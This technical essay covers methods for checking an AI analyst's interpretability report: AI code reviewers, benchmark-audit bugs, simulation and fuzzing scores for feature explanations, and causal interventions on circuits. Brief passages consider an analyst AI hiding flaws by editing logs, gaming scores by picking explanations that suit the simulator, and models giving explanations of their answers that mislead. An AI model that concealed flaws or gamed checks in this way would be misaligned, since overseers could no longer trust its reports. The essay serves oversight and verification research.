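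A program read more than once counts as flagged if a serious problem is found in at least one reading. The last two columns below are calculated with the formula for residual error, for a batch of 1,000 programs in which 20% are wrong.

| Reader | Recall | False-positive rate | Chance that a pass is wrong | Flags per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, 1 reading | 10.7% | about 4.5% | 19% | 57 |
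| GPT-5.6 Terra, 8 readings | 30.0% | 16.0% | 17% | 188 |
| The same, with one added instruction | 60.9% | 36.7% | 13% | 415 |
| Three models, 20 readings in all | 48.2% | 36.0% | 17% | 384 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 4 readings | 32.7% | 10.7% | 16% | 151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 8 readings | 3.6% | 3.3% | 20% | 34 |
| The same, counting minor findings | 59.1% | 34.0% | 13% | 390 |

**Repeated reading** nearly tripled Terra's recall to about 30%, and the eighth reading still added about 2 percentage points. Eight readings would have caught about 60% of the defects if each defect had the same 10.7% chance of detection in every reading, independent of the other readings, but some defects are much easier for the model to detect than others. False positives also increased, by one percentage point for about every 1.7 points of recall gained.

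**A different vendor's model** is a reasonable precaution, but Dong's figures do not show how much it helps. Sonnet, which comes from Anthropic like the model that wrote the programs, caught 4 of the 110 defects, while Terra, from another vendor, caught 33. This gap may not mean that Anthropic's models overlook each other's mistakes, because Sonnet also flagged far fewer correct programs, 5 against Terra's 24. When Dong counted every finding instead of only the serious ones, Sonnet's recall rose to 59.1%, well above Terra's 34.5% on the same rule, although Sonnet's false-positive rate was also higher. Sonnet also ran on a setting that makes its answers nearly identical each time, so it had little to gain from eight readings.

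**Changing the instruction** was the cheapest way to raise recall. Adding a sentence that told Terra to "find what the visible tests do not cover" doubled recall to 60.9%, but also more than doubled the false-positive rate. Pooling 20 readings from three models had about the same false-positive rate and lower recall. In a separate experiment where Haiku revised its programs once after the review, the added sentence raised the share that passed the hidden tests by 5.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

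The wording of the task mattered just as much for scientific code. SciCode divides each research problem into steps, and the AI reader had to judge the program for one step. When the task opened with the whole problem, eight readings by Terra flagged 87.7% of the defective programs but also 68.7% of the correct ones, partly because it objected that a single step did not solve the whole problem. When the task named the step, Terra flagged 72.8% of the same defective programs and 36.0% of the correct ones. If 20% of programs were defective, this change would barely affect the chance that a program that passes is defective, which would go from about 9% to 10%. But flags per 1,000 programs would fall from 725 to 434, saving experts about 145 hours if each flag takes half an hour to check.

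This is why a recall figure means little on its own. Sonnet's recall was 3.6% or 59.1% depending only on which findings counted. Even the full operating point applies only to the instructions and material used to measure it. Terra's recall was much lower on ordinary code than on scientific code, partly because one set of tests had already missed the defects in the ordinary code.

A defective program can also be flagged for the wrong reason. Dong had kept the text of the findings for one of Terra's readings of the defective programs. Terra reported findings on 9 programs, but the findings described the actual failure in only 5 to 7 of them.

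Twenty readings by three models missed 57 of the 110 defects, though some of these misses were probably unavoidable. Two AI raters judged that for 44 of the 57, the task description did not make clear what the program should have done. Similarly, a second reader cannot reliably correct the sample report's unclear deception labels.

The only raters in these studies were two AI models, Claude and GPT-6 Astra. Claude also designed and ran the studies under Dong's direction. GPT-6 Astra also reviewed the reports and was one of the models being compared. The explanations of why a reader missed something depend on these ratings, so they are less certain than the counts of recall and false positives, which come from tests or planted faults.

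### Giving the reader the logs and the code

An AI reader that sees only a finished report has little information to judge it by. Luo and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash look for four flaws in AI-run research projects: poorly chosen benchmarks, test data leaking into training, misused measures and selective reporting. For each flaw, they assembled 200 cases, half of them flawed.

| What the reader saw | Recall | False-positive rate |
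|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 47.0% | 44.3% |
| Paper, logs and code | 78.3% | 30.0% |

Given only the paper, the reader did barely better than chance. Adding logs and code improved both numbers together, which neither the extra readings nor the added instruction in Dong's study did. Recall for selective reporting rose from 32% to 67%, as expected, since a paper does not list the experiments it leaves out. However, Luo and colleagues had planted some of the flaws and edited the logs to match. An analyst that wanted to hide a flaw would not leave that evidence, so the platform that runs the experiments should write the logs, and the analyst should be unable to edit them.

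Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, found a similar but smaller gain. Their AI auditor, which looks for faulty tasks in benchmarks, found major faults in 8.5% more tasks when it could read records of earlier attempts at them. Without those records, it still reported major faults in 42.2% of 3,900 tasks from safety benchmarks. People who reviewed a sample of its major findings from various fields agreed fully with 73% of them. Even allowing for the auditor's mistakes, an analyst's benchmark score can be traceable to its source and reproducible but still not measure what its name suggests.

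### When the audit itself is broken

Checks are software too, and a bug in one can produce a convincing result. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) recorded every such bug they encountered while auditing five safety benchmarks on two small language models. They altered the questions and measured how the scores changed. Changing only a question's format should not affect the score, but changing its meaning often should.

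One of their edits changed the labels on the answer options but stored the new labels in a place the scoring program did not read, so on two benchmarks the model received every edited question unchanged. Anyone reading the scores would have concluded that formatting did not affect the model. An automatic check for unchanged questions missed the error because it inspected the output of a different file.

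Another bug reversed the meaning of a result. On a benchmark that pairs stereotyped sentences with less stereotyped ones, the software counted the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer. One model's score of 0.99 looked like near-perfect fairness, but it meant the model chose the stereotyped sentence almost every time.

Li and colleagues introduced a third bug while fixing the first. The new scoring program looked for two possible answers among the model's 50 most likely next tokens. For most questions it found neither and used a default. The measured effect of rewording the questions was therefore exactly zero, and the researchers noticed the bug only when they looked at the individual probabilities.

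All three results would have passed tracing, and re-running would have reproduced them. Li and colleagues recommend inspecting the actual input to the scoring program and adding, for every repair, a test that fails on the old code. They also want auditors to publish a log of their bugs, including the wrong number each bug produced and how much the repair changed it. Their paper is a single case study, so it shows that such bugs happen but not how common they are.

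Dong's study also had an error that the automatic checks missed. In an experiment on clearer task descriptions, the AI reader did 384 readings of the wrong program. The checks had correctly confirmed that the program was identical under every description, but it was the same wrong program each time. The AI reviewer missed the error too. The agent running the study found it while reading through a rating sheet, when it noticed that a program gave the right answer where it was supposed to give a wrong one. Reading a few items from beginning to end is slow, but it can reveal mistakes that nobody thought to write a check for.

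### The cost for the sample report

Dong gives no price per reading, so the costs here are assumptions. Suppose the analyst's work divides into 100 packages, each with a script, its log and the numbers taken from it. Suppose also that tracing and re-running have resolved the inconsistencies, but the code in 10 packages is still wrong. In one reading of scientific code, with the better task wording, Terra had 61.7% recall and a 19.8% false-positive rate. At those rates, the AI reader would flag about 6 of the 10 wrong packages and about 18 of the 90 sound ones.

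| Step | Computing | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|
| Set up the evidence format and the checks | – | 4 |
| Run the experiments again | $500 | – |
| One AI reading of each package, at $1 | $100 | – |
| Read a few items from beginning to end | – | 2 |
| Settle 24 flags at 30 minutes each | – | 12 |
| Total | $600 | 18 |

At $150 an hour, the total is $3,300, more than the $2,000 the analyst spent but about a twentieth of the $60,000 it would cost to redo the report. Checking later reports in the same format would cost $2,700 each, because the setup would already be done. About 5% of the packages that pass would still have wrong code, down from 10%.

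Seven more readings would cost $700 in computing and catch about one more wrong package. They would also raise the number of flags from 24 to about 40, and the experts would need another 8 hours, or $1,200, to settle the extra flags.

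## Scoring explanations by simulation

Tracing and re-running can confirm the sample report's numbers for its "French text" feature, but not that "French text" is the right explanation. The feature might respond to every Romance language, or only to French news articles, and the analyst may never have tried a passage that would distinguish these possibilities. An AI can use the explanation to predict where the feature should be active in other text, and a program can compare the predictions with the real activity, so the check needs little expert time.

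### Predicting a feature's activity from its explanation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced this method at OpenAI. They used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A neuron is a single unit of a network, but the same procedure works for the features of a sparse autoencoder:

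1. An *explainer* model reads passages on which the neuron is very active, with the activity shown for each token, and writes a short explanation.
2. A *simulator* model reads the explanation and a set of passages without the activity, and predicts how active the neuron is on each token.
3. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and the real activity. This is the simulation score.

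If a is the real activity on a token, p the predicted activity, and ā and p̄ their averages, the score is

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

with each sum taken over all tokens in all passages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activity, and 0 means that they are unrelated to it.

The example text is the eight words "Bonjour mes amis he said then guten Abend", each treated as one token. The table shows a feature that responds to French, alongside the predictions a simulator might make from three explanations.

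| | Bonjour | mes | amis | he | said | then | guten | Abend | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| "French text" (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |
| "Foreign words" (too broad) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.59 |
| "Verbs of speaking" (shuffled) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.29 |

The real activity averages 1, so its deviations are 1, 2, 2 and then −1 five times, and their squares add up to 14. For "French text", the squared deviations of the predictions add up to 1.875, and the products of the real and predicted deviations add up to 5, which gives a score of 5/√(14 × 1.875) = 0.98. "Foreign words" wrongly predicts activity on the two German words, which lowers the sum of products to 3 and the score to 0.59. The last explanation, taken from a different feature, scores −1/√(14 × 0.875) = −0.29. A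 shuffled explanation can score above or below zero on a single short passage, but the average over many features should be close to zero.

Bills and colleagues found more than 1,000 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI said that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. In *Automated Interpretability*, their university notes on the method, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) give an average score of 0.147 for one layer. They also report that people preferred high-scoring explanations, which suggests that the score measures something real.

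### Errors that the test passages miss

If the passage above had ended in "good night" instead of "guten Abend", the explanation "foreign words" would have led to the same predictions as "French text" and also scored 0.98. A simulation score can expose a wrong explanation only if the passages include a case where the wrong explanation and the right one lead to different predictions.

Such cases can be rare. Bills and colleagues scored explanations on five passages with very high activity and five random ones. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" and an explanation that reads "the years 2000 and 2001". If a share q of all passages contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages contains it is 1 − (1 − q)⁵, or about 5q when q is small. If one passage in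 a thousand contains "2001", the test would miss the error 99.5% of the time, and the half-wrong explanation could get a perfect score.

Huang and colleagues then deliberately looked for such errors. They took 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8 and had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases each one covered. They also searched a large body of text for strings on which each neuron was active. On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the strings its explanation covered, and the explanation covered 50% of the strings on which the neuron was active. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Even within this top group, explanations with higher simulation scores did not get better results.

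Using only random passages may leave an explanation untested. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that if a feature is active on about one token in 10,000, a random sample may contain no active tokens. A useful set therefore needs passages where the feature is active, random passages, and near misses, such as Spanish text for the "French text" feature.

Vague wording is harder to fix. More than 30% of the explanations by Bills and colleagues contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. The simulator has to guess which meaning is intended, so the score partly measures how well it guesses.

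### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the simulator predicts a value for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) replaced these predictions with yes-or-no questions. In *detection*, an AI scorer is given the explanation and a passage, and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In *fuzzing*, some of the passage's tokens are marked, and the scorer predicts whether the feature is active on those tokens.

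Researchers usually report the result as *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of correct items that the scorer accepts and the share of incorrect items that it rejects. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average.

The two tests catch different mistakes. EleutherAI, the research group behind both, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" names the right token, so it can do well in fuzzing, but it does badly in detection if the passages include "stop" in other contexts. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both tests.

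They also published costs per 100,000 features, with 100 passages for each. Scaled down to the 1,000 explanations in the sample report, these are:

| Score | With Llama 70B | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $5.88 | $55 |
| Fuzzing | $6.76 | $62 |
| Simulation, all tokens in one call | $36 | $315 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | $187 | $2,191 |

Checking an explanation by detection or fuzzing with Llama costs less than a cent, but that is about 30 times the cost of writing one. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing at $200 per million explanations. Both costs are trivial next to that of an expert's time. The ratio depends mostly on how many passages are used to score each explanation. When EleutherAI used only five, checking cost slightly less than writing.

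Human raters cost far more. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, 2026) budgeted about $2.20 for crowd workers to rate one explanation, or $2,200 for 1,000, even with techniques that cut the cost about 40-fold. The cheaper automated scores agree fairly well with human ratings. On 81 explanations, Paulo and colleagues found rank correlations with human ratings of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

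### Scores that change with the draw

If a score measures the quality of an explanation, it should stay about the same when the checker picks a different random set of passages. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues tested this in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), using about 250 features from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied the body of text, the random draw of passages, the explainer model and the wording of the explanation. They also compared three sparse autoencoder designs, because researchers often use these scores to decide which design gives the most understandable features.

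The four procedural choices together affected every score more than the autoencoder's design did, on both models. The draw of passages alone accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia, while the design accounted for less than 7%. When a paper reports a better score for a new autoencoder, the improvement may therefore come from the choice of passages.

For a checker who wants to know which explanations are wrong, the more important result concerns single features. Van der Ben and colleagues measured reliability as

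reliability = B / (B + W)

where B is the variance between features and W is the variance of one feature's score when the conditions change. Across draws, the reliability of simulation was slightly below zero on both models, which in practice means zero. The ten features with the highest simulation scores on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as two random lists would. Someone who flagged the 100 lowest-scoring explanations could thus flag a mostly different 100 the next day.

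Average scores were much steadier. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four bodies of text. Claims about the explanations as a group are therefore better supported than claims about any one of them.

Averaging k draws can help because it divides W by k, which makes reliability B / (B + W/k). The first column below gives the values van der Ben and colleagues measured, and the others are calculated from the formula.

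| Score and model | 1 draw | 5 draws | 10 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, Pythia-160M | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Fuzzing, Apertus-8B | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Detection, Pythia-160M | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Detection, Apertus-8B | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Simulation, both models | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Van der Ben and colleagues treat reliability below 0.5 as poor. By that standard, ten draws are enough in three of the five rows, and no number of draws would bring simulation up to 0.5. Fuzzing looks best here, but when the researchers only reworded the explanations, its reliability was about 0.25, against roughly 0.9 for simulation and detection. Low reliability can also occur without a flaw in the scoring method. If all the explanations are about equally good, B is small and there are few real differences to measure.

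### Rules that never read the explanation

A high score can also come from how the test was built. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen (2026) looked for explanation-free rules, which answer a test's questions from clues in its construction.

Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their explanations, stores the results of fuzzing tests in which AI scorers judged features of GPT-2 Small. Chen reconstructed the marks for 500 random features. Passages where the feature was inactive had 3.6 marks on average, compared with 1.9 where it was active. This happened because the code marked only tokens with at least 30% of the peak activity on active passages, but counted every active token, however weak, when deciding how many marks to put on inactive ones. For one feature, every inactive passage had two marks and every active passage had one, so a person who knew this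 could sort all 25 passages without knowing what the feature was.

Chen's rule is to answer "no" if a passage has the number of marks that the code gives to inactive passages, and "yes" otherwise. Its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the AI scorers, which had read the explanations. The rule needs that number as an input. In a preregistered test on 500 further features, a version that uses only the visible marks still reached 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the AI scorers.

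Simulation tests had similar leaks. Neuronpedia's stored passages are 17 tokens long, and activity peaks on the ninth token in 91% of the active ones. Predicting activity only on that token gives a simulation score of 0.732. In the data that OpenAI released in 2023, the five most active passages always come first. Predicting activity throughout those five and nowhere else scored 0.227 on 400 neurons, while GPT-4 using the explanations scored 0.160.

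These rules show that the answers could be found without the explanations, but the AI scorers may not have used the rules. Chen rebuilt the fuzzing test so that active and inactive passages had the same distribution of marks. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, which is chance, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001. Another scorer, Gemini 2.0 Flash, may have relied on whether the middle token was marked, because it accepted active passages 24 percentage points less often when that token had no mark.

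Chen concludes that the *level* of such a score is little guide to the quality of the explanation, but that the results do not show that published rankings of features or autoencoders are wrong. Scores from the leaky passages and from repaired ones ranked 49 features in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.73. This is weak reassurance, because the test for distorted rankings also detected nothing in all 200 trials where Chen deliberately added a clue to half of the features.

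To fix the simulation test, Chen cut ordinary web text into 64-token passages at random positions, so that the peak in activity could fall on any token. Predicting activity on the middle token now scored 0.003. Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers, scored 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The open model Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 and 0.019. Jev's 0.331 is better evidence than a score of 0.838 that a counting rule can beat, because it almost disappears when the explanations are shuffled.

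### What a correct explanation leaves open

Even a perfect test of this kind would establish only what a feature responds to. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on trained Pythia models and on copies with random weights. The random copies had learned nothing, but in the largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, their features got fuzzing scores close to those of the trained model. A control that fed the trained model noise instead of words scored near chance. The scores distinguished trained from random copies better in smaller models.

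The scores for the random copies may have been correct. Many of their features were active on just one or a few tokens, and "this feature responds to the word 'the'" can be true of a network with random weights, because each word still enters it as a distinct list of numbers. In the trained models, features in later layers covered a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts, but the fuzzing score did not reflect this difference. Scoring a random copy of the target model is therefore a useful extra control when an analyst presents the target model's features as evidence of what it has *learned*.

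A feature can also match its explanation but have no effect on the model's behaviour. Huang and colleagues tested this with tasks such as naming the capital of a country. They ran the model on one country, replaced the activity of selected neurons with their activity from a run on another country, and checked whether the answer changed to match the second country. On most tasks, neurons selected by their explanations changed the answers about as often as randomly selected neurons. Neurons with explanations about numbers did better, but still far worse than neurons the researchers had selected by directly measuring how closely their activity followed the concept.

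A correct explanation can also score poorly. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes a model produce words associated with reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple pattern. Its detection score was only 0.6. If the analyst had written "promotes words about reputation", a checker that relied on detection would probably have wrongly flagged it. For such features, Paulo and colleagues propose a score based on intervention.

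An average over 1,000 explanations counts every feature equally, although some features matter much more than others. In autoencoders with 4,000 to 128,000 features, Zhang and Wang found that the ten most frequently active features typically supplied 7.8% of all activity on an input. The features with the largest share of activity were also harder to explain than the rest, so a checker should report these features' scores separately.

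### A protocol for the sample report

These results suggest the following procedure for the 1,000 feature explanations:

1. **Use new, natural text.** The checker takes ordinary text that the analyst has not seen and cuts it at random positions. Before scoring anything, the checker confirms that the feature's recorded activity can be reproduced. When Chen left out the marker that opens a text, the recomputed activity had a correlation of 0.08 with the stored values. With the marker, it was 0.98.
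2. **Include difficult passages.** Each explanation gets 100 passages, some with strong activity, some with weak activity, some random and some near misses.
3. **Score with detection and fuzzing.** In fuzzing, correct and incorrect passages get the same distribution of marks.
4. **Repeat with shuffled explanations.** Each feature gets the explanation of another feature, on the same passages.
5. **Run explanation-free rules.** A program answers the same questions from the number of marks, their position and the order of the passages.
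6. **Average ten draws.** The checker reports how much each feature's score varied between them.

Following Chen, the checker treats the scores as evidence about the explanations only if the real explanations beat the best rule that uses no explanation and the shuffled explanations do not. Explanations with a low average score then go to an expert.

One round of detection and fuzzing on 1,000 explanations costs $12.64 at the Llama prices above. Ten draws, each with real and shuffled explanations, cost about $253. At Claude 3.5 Sonnet prices they would cost $2,340, more than the $2,000 the analyst spent on the whole report. The explanation-free rules cost almost nothing. These figures exclude the cost of running the target model on the new text, which depends on the model's size. Four flags take two expert hours, or $300, which is more than the ten draws cost at Llama prices.

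The analyst must not have used the same test to choose its explanations. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines the best explanation of a feature as the one with the highest simulation score. An analyst that writes twenty candidates and keeps the one with the highest score will sometimes keep one that scored well by chance on the passages used, or because it happens to suit the simulator. Testing on new passages removes the first advantage, and using a simulator from a different model family may reduce the second.

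A pass shows that the explanation predicts the feature's activity on this kind of text better than an unrelated explanation would, but the wording may still be too broad or too narrow. A shuffled explanation is completely wrong, so a scorer that rejects it may still accept "Romance languages" for a feature that responds only to French. None of these studies measured how often detection or fuzzing catches such near misses at a given false-positive rate, so they provide no recall figure for the residual error formula. The checker could estimate recall by deliberately broadening or narrowing 100 explanations that experts have confirmed and counting how many altered versions fail.

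### Explanations of behaviour

The same idea works for explanations of what a model does. If an explanation of a model's answer is right, reading it should help someone predict how the model will answer when the question changes.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with the explanations that 18 models gave for their own answers. A model might judge from a short description whether a patient has heart disease, and then explain its judgement. The researchers took a second patient from the same dataset who differed in at most two respects, such as age. Another AI, the predictor, saw the first patient, the model's answer and the second patient. It predicted the model's answer for the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

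gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises prediction accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of questions on health, business and ethics, the gain was between 11% and 37%, depending on the model. The baseline is the prediction made without the explanation, so clues in the questions cannot inflate the gain.

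Some explanations misled the predictors. In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, all five gave the wrong answer after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to do nothing and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

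A model's own explanations helped more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. An AI analyst also explains its target from outside, so it may do worse than these figures suggest unless its experiments on the target make up for the difference.

Part of such a gain can come from information about the task. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, asked models questions about short passages and had an AI predict their answers to other questions about the same passages. Explanations written after answering raised the share of exactly correct predictions by only 3 to 4 percentage points, while reasoning written before answering raised it by 18 to 24 points. Hong and Roth then gave the predictor one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model's answers. Llama 3 8B's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and of the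 other two models' answers by about 18, so about three quarters of the gain had little to do with Llama in particular. This comparison serves as a control, as a shuffled explanation does for features, and a gain reported without it is hard to interpret.

The results are worse on less tidy material. *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) used cases of model behaviour "in the wild" and reports that the ordinary explanations of two Qwen models did not help any of five predictors. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The researchers suggest that their results may differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks were different. The patients in Mayne and colleagues' study came from tables with a few columns.

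In the sample report, this test suits the claim that the model goes along with users who state a wrong answer. The checker could write 200 new conversations that vary how confident the user is or which wrong answer they give. A predictor would then guess what the model does in each, once with the analyst's account, once without it, and once with an account of some other behaviour. If the guesses were clearly more accurate with the analyst's account, that would support its description of *when* the model gives in. It would not test the report's claim about which attention heads are responsible, since the predictor sees only conversations.

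## Testing a claimed mechanism by intervening on the model

According to the sample report, a handful of attention heads make the model go along with users who state a wrong answer. Suppose the analyst noticed that these heads are strongly active in 95% of the conversations in which the model gives in, and in only 5% of the others. The heads may still not cause the behaviour. They might detect that the user has stated an opinion, while other heads use that information to change the answer. Or they might respond to a decision computed in an earlier layer. In both cases, their activity would predict the behaviour, but switching them off would not change it.

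Simulation scores have the same limit. Paulo and Belrose (2026) call them entirely correlational in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*. To find out whether the heads affect the answer, a checker has to change their activity and see whether the answer changes.

### Removing a component

*Ablation* replaces a component's output with a value that carries no information about the current input. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used it to study how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and higher logits mean higher probabilities. Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the correct name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the wrong one. That difference makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John", since e^3.56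 ≈ 35.

The simplest ablation sets a head's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on the head's usual output. Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way, so they replaced the head's output with its average over sentences with the same wording but three different names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". This average keeps the information that a name appears in a certain place, but not which name is repeated.

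If removing an attention head changes nothing, that is evidence against the claim that the head matters, but it is not conclusive. In GPT-2 Small, three heads copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. When Wang and colleagues removed all three, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads did the copying instead. A checker who relied on removal alone would have wrongly rejected the claim that the three heads matter.

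### Patching in activity from another input

*Activation patching* replaces a component's activity with its own activity on a different input:

1. The checker runs the model on the original sentence and records the logit difference.
2. The checker runs it on a second sentence that differs in one respect, and saves the activity of the chosen heads.
3. The checker runs the original sentence again with the saved activity inserted, and measures how far the output moves.

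Wang and colleagues did this with the four heads that steer attention away from "John". They claimed that these heads pass on two facts, which name is repeated and where it first appears. The sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" also repeats "John", but its first "John" is in the other position. If the claim is right, inserting the heads' activity from this sentence should steer attention away from the position of "Mary" in the original and shift the model's prediction towards "John". The table shows the average logit difference for each combination of inserted facts.

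| Repeated name in the inserted activity | Original position | Opposite position |
|---|---|---|
| John, as in the original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Mary | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A negative number means that the model preferred "John". If the last column had stayed close to 3.55, the claim about position would have been wrong. The six results roughly fit the formula 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name, where position is 1 or −1 and name is 1, 0 or −1. Position therefore matters more than the name, a difference that ablation could not have revealed.

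In the sample report, the checker could pair each conversation in which the user states a wrong answer with a copy in which the user states none. Suppose the right answer's logit is 2 above the wrong answer's in the copy and 1 below it in the original. The checker inserts the heads' activity from the original into the copy. If the difference in the copy drops from 2 to −0.4, the heads have reproduced 2.4 of the 3-point drop, or 80% of the effect. A figure near zero, or no higher than randomly chosen heads produce, would refute the claim.

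### Causal scrubbing

Patching usually tests one part of an explanation at a time. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from a nonprofit AI safety group, introduced a way to test all of it at once. The analyst first writes the explanation as a diagram that lists which parts of the model matter and what fact each one represents. A program then works backwards from the output and makes every replacement that the explanation allows:

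- If a part matters, the program inserts its activity from a random input on which the represented fact is the same.
- If a part does not matter, the program inserts its activity from any random input.

If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before. A large drop means something in the explanation is wrong or missing.

For example, suppose an analyst claimed that the four heads in the Mary-and-John circuit carry *only* the position of the repeated name. The program could test this by replacing the heads' activity with their activity from a sentence about Anna and Tom in which the repeated name first appears in the same position. The table above shows that this replacement lowers the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45, a loss of 31%, so the claim leaves something out.

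Redwood Research tried the method on a small model that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. Their explanation preserved 88% or 84% of the model's performance, depending on which part they tested, and 72% when they tested the whole. They also tested the standard account of *induction heads*, which continue a repeated sequence by looking up what came next the first time. A simple version of that account preserved only 35%. Adding several more routes for information raised this to 86%.

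It is unclear which of these scores should count as a pass. The team later commented that a score of 95% would have suggested the explanation was basically correct, but a much lower score could mean either that it missed minor factors or that it was useless. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, wrote that the results helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research. He also doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size.

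### Faithful, complete and minimal circuits

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit. Let M be the whole model and C the circuit. Let F be the average logit difference that remains after the checker removes every head outside a given set. The symbol ∖ means "without".

**Faithfulness** requires the circuit to perform about as well as the whole model, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. Their circuit of 26 heads had a logit difference of 3.10, which is 87% of the model's 3.56. They kept the MLPs (the parts of each layer that process every token separately) running. The model could not do the task with all the MLPs after the first layer removed, so the 26 heads do not produce the 87% on their own.

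**Completeness** requires the circuit C and the model M to perform similarly after the checker removes the same heads K from both, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every K inside the circuit. This criterion reveals missing backup heads. A simpler circuit without them came within 0.1 of the model's performance, closer than the full circuit did. But when the researchers removed parts of the simpler circuit from both, the model performed much better than what remained of the circuit.

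**Minimality** requires every head v in the circuit to contribute something. For each v there should be some set K such that |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. For example, the circuit's logit difference was 0.24 with all four attention-steering heads removed, and 1.01 with one of them put back. That head's score is 0.77, or 22% of the original logit difference of 3.56. Every head in the circuit scored at least 1%.

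A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all for completeness. Wang and colleagues first tested random subsets and whole groups of heads, and their circuit passed. They then built subsets one head at a time, choosing heads that had a large effect, and found gaps of up to 3.09, almost the whole logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete, which the random tests did not detect.

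Other published circuits also have flaws. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) tested six published circuits. Removing 20% of the connections from two of them had little effect on how well those circuits approximated the model.

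### Scoring a feature explanation by its effects

Interventions can also test explanations of features that are easier to describe by their effects, such as one that makes a model write about reputation. Paulo and colleagues proposed an *intervention score*, which measures how well an explanation fits what the model writes when someone changes the feature.

For each prompt, the model writes one continuation normally and another with the feature changed. A second AI, the scorer, then estimates how probable the explanation is, given each text. The score is

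S = average log p(explanation | changed text) − average log p(explanation | normal text)

If the scorer gives "words about reputation" a probability of 2% after a normal text and 10% after a changed one, that prompt contributes log(0.10/0.02) ≈ 1.6. If the average across prompts is near zero, the explanation does not describe the feature's effect.

A strong enough intervention can make the model write the same words whatever the prompt, and that effect is easy to describe, so the researchers compare only interventions of equal strength. They measure strength by how much the intervention shifts the next-token probabilities, using the average of Σ p·log(p/q), where p is a token's normal probability and q is its probability after the intervention.

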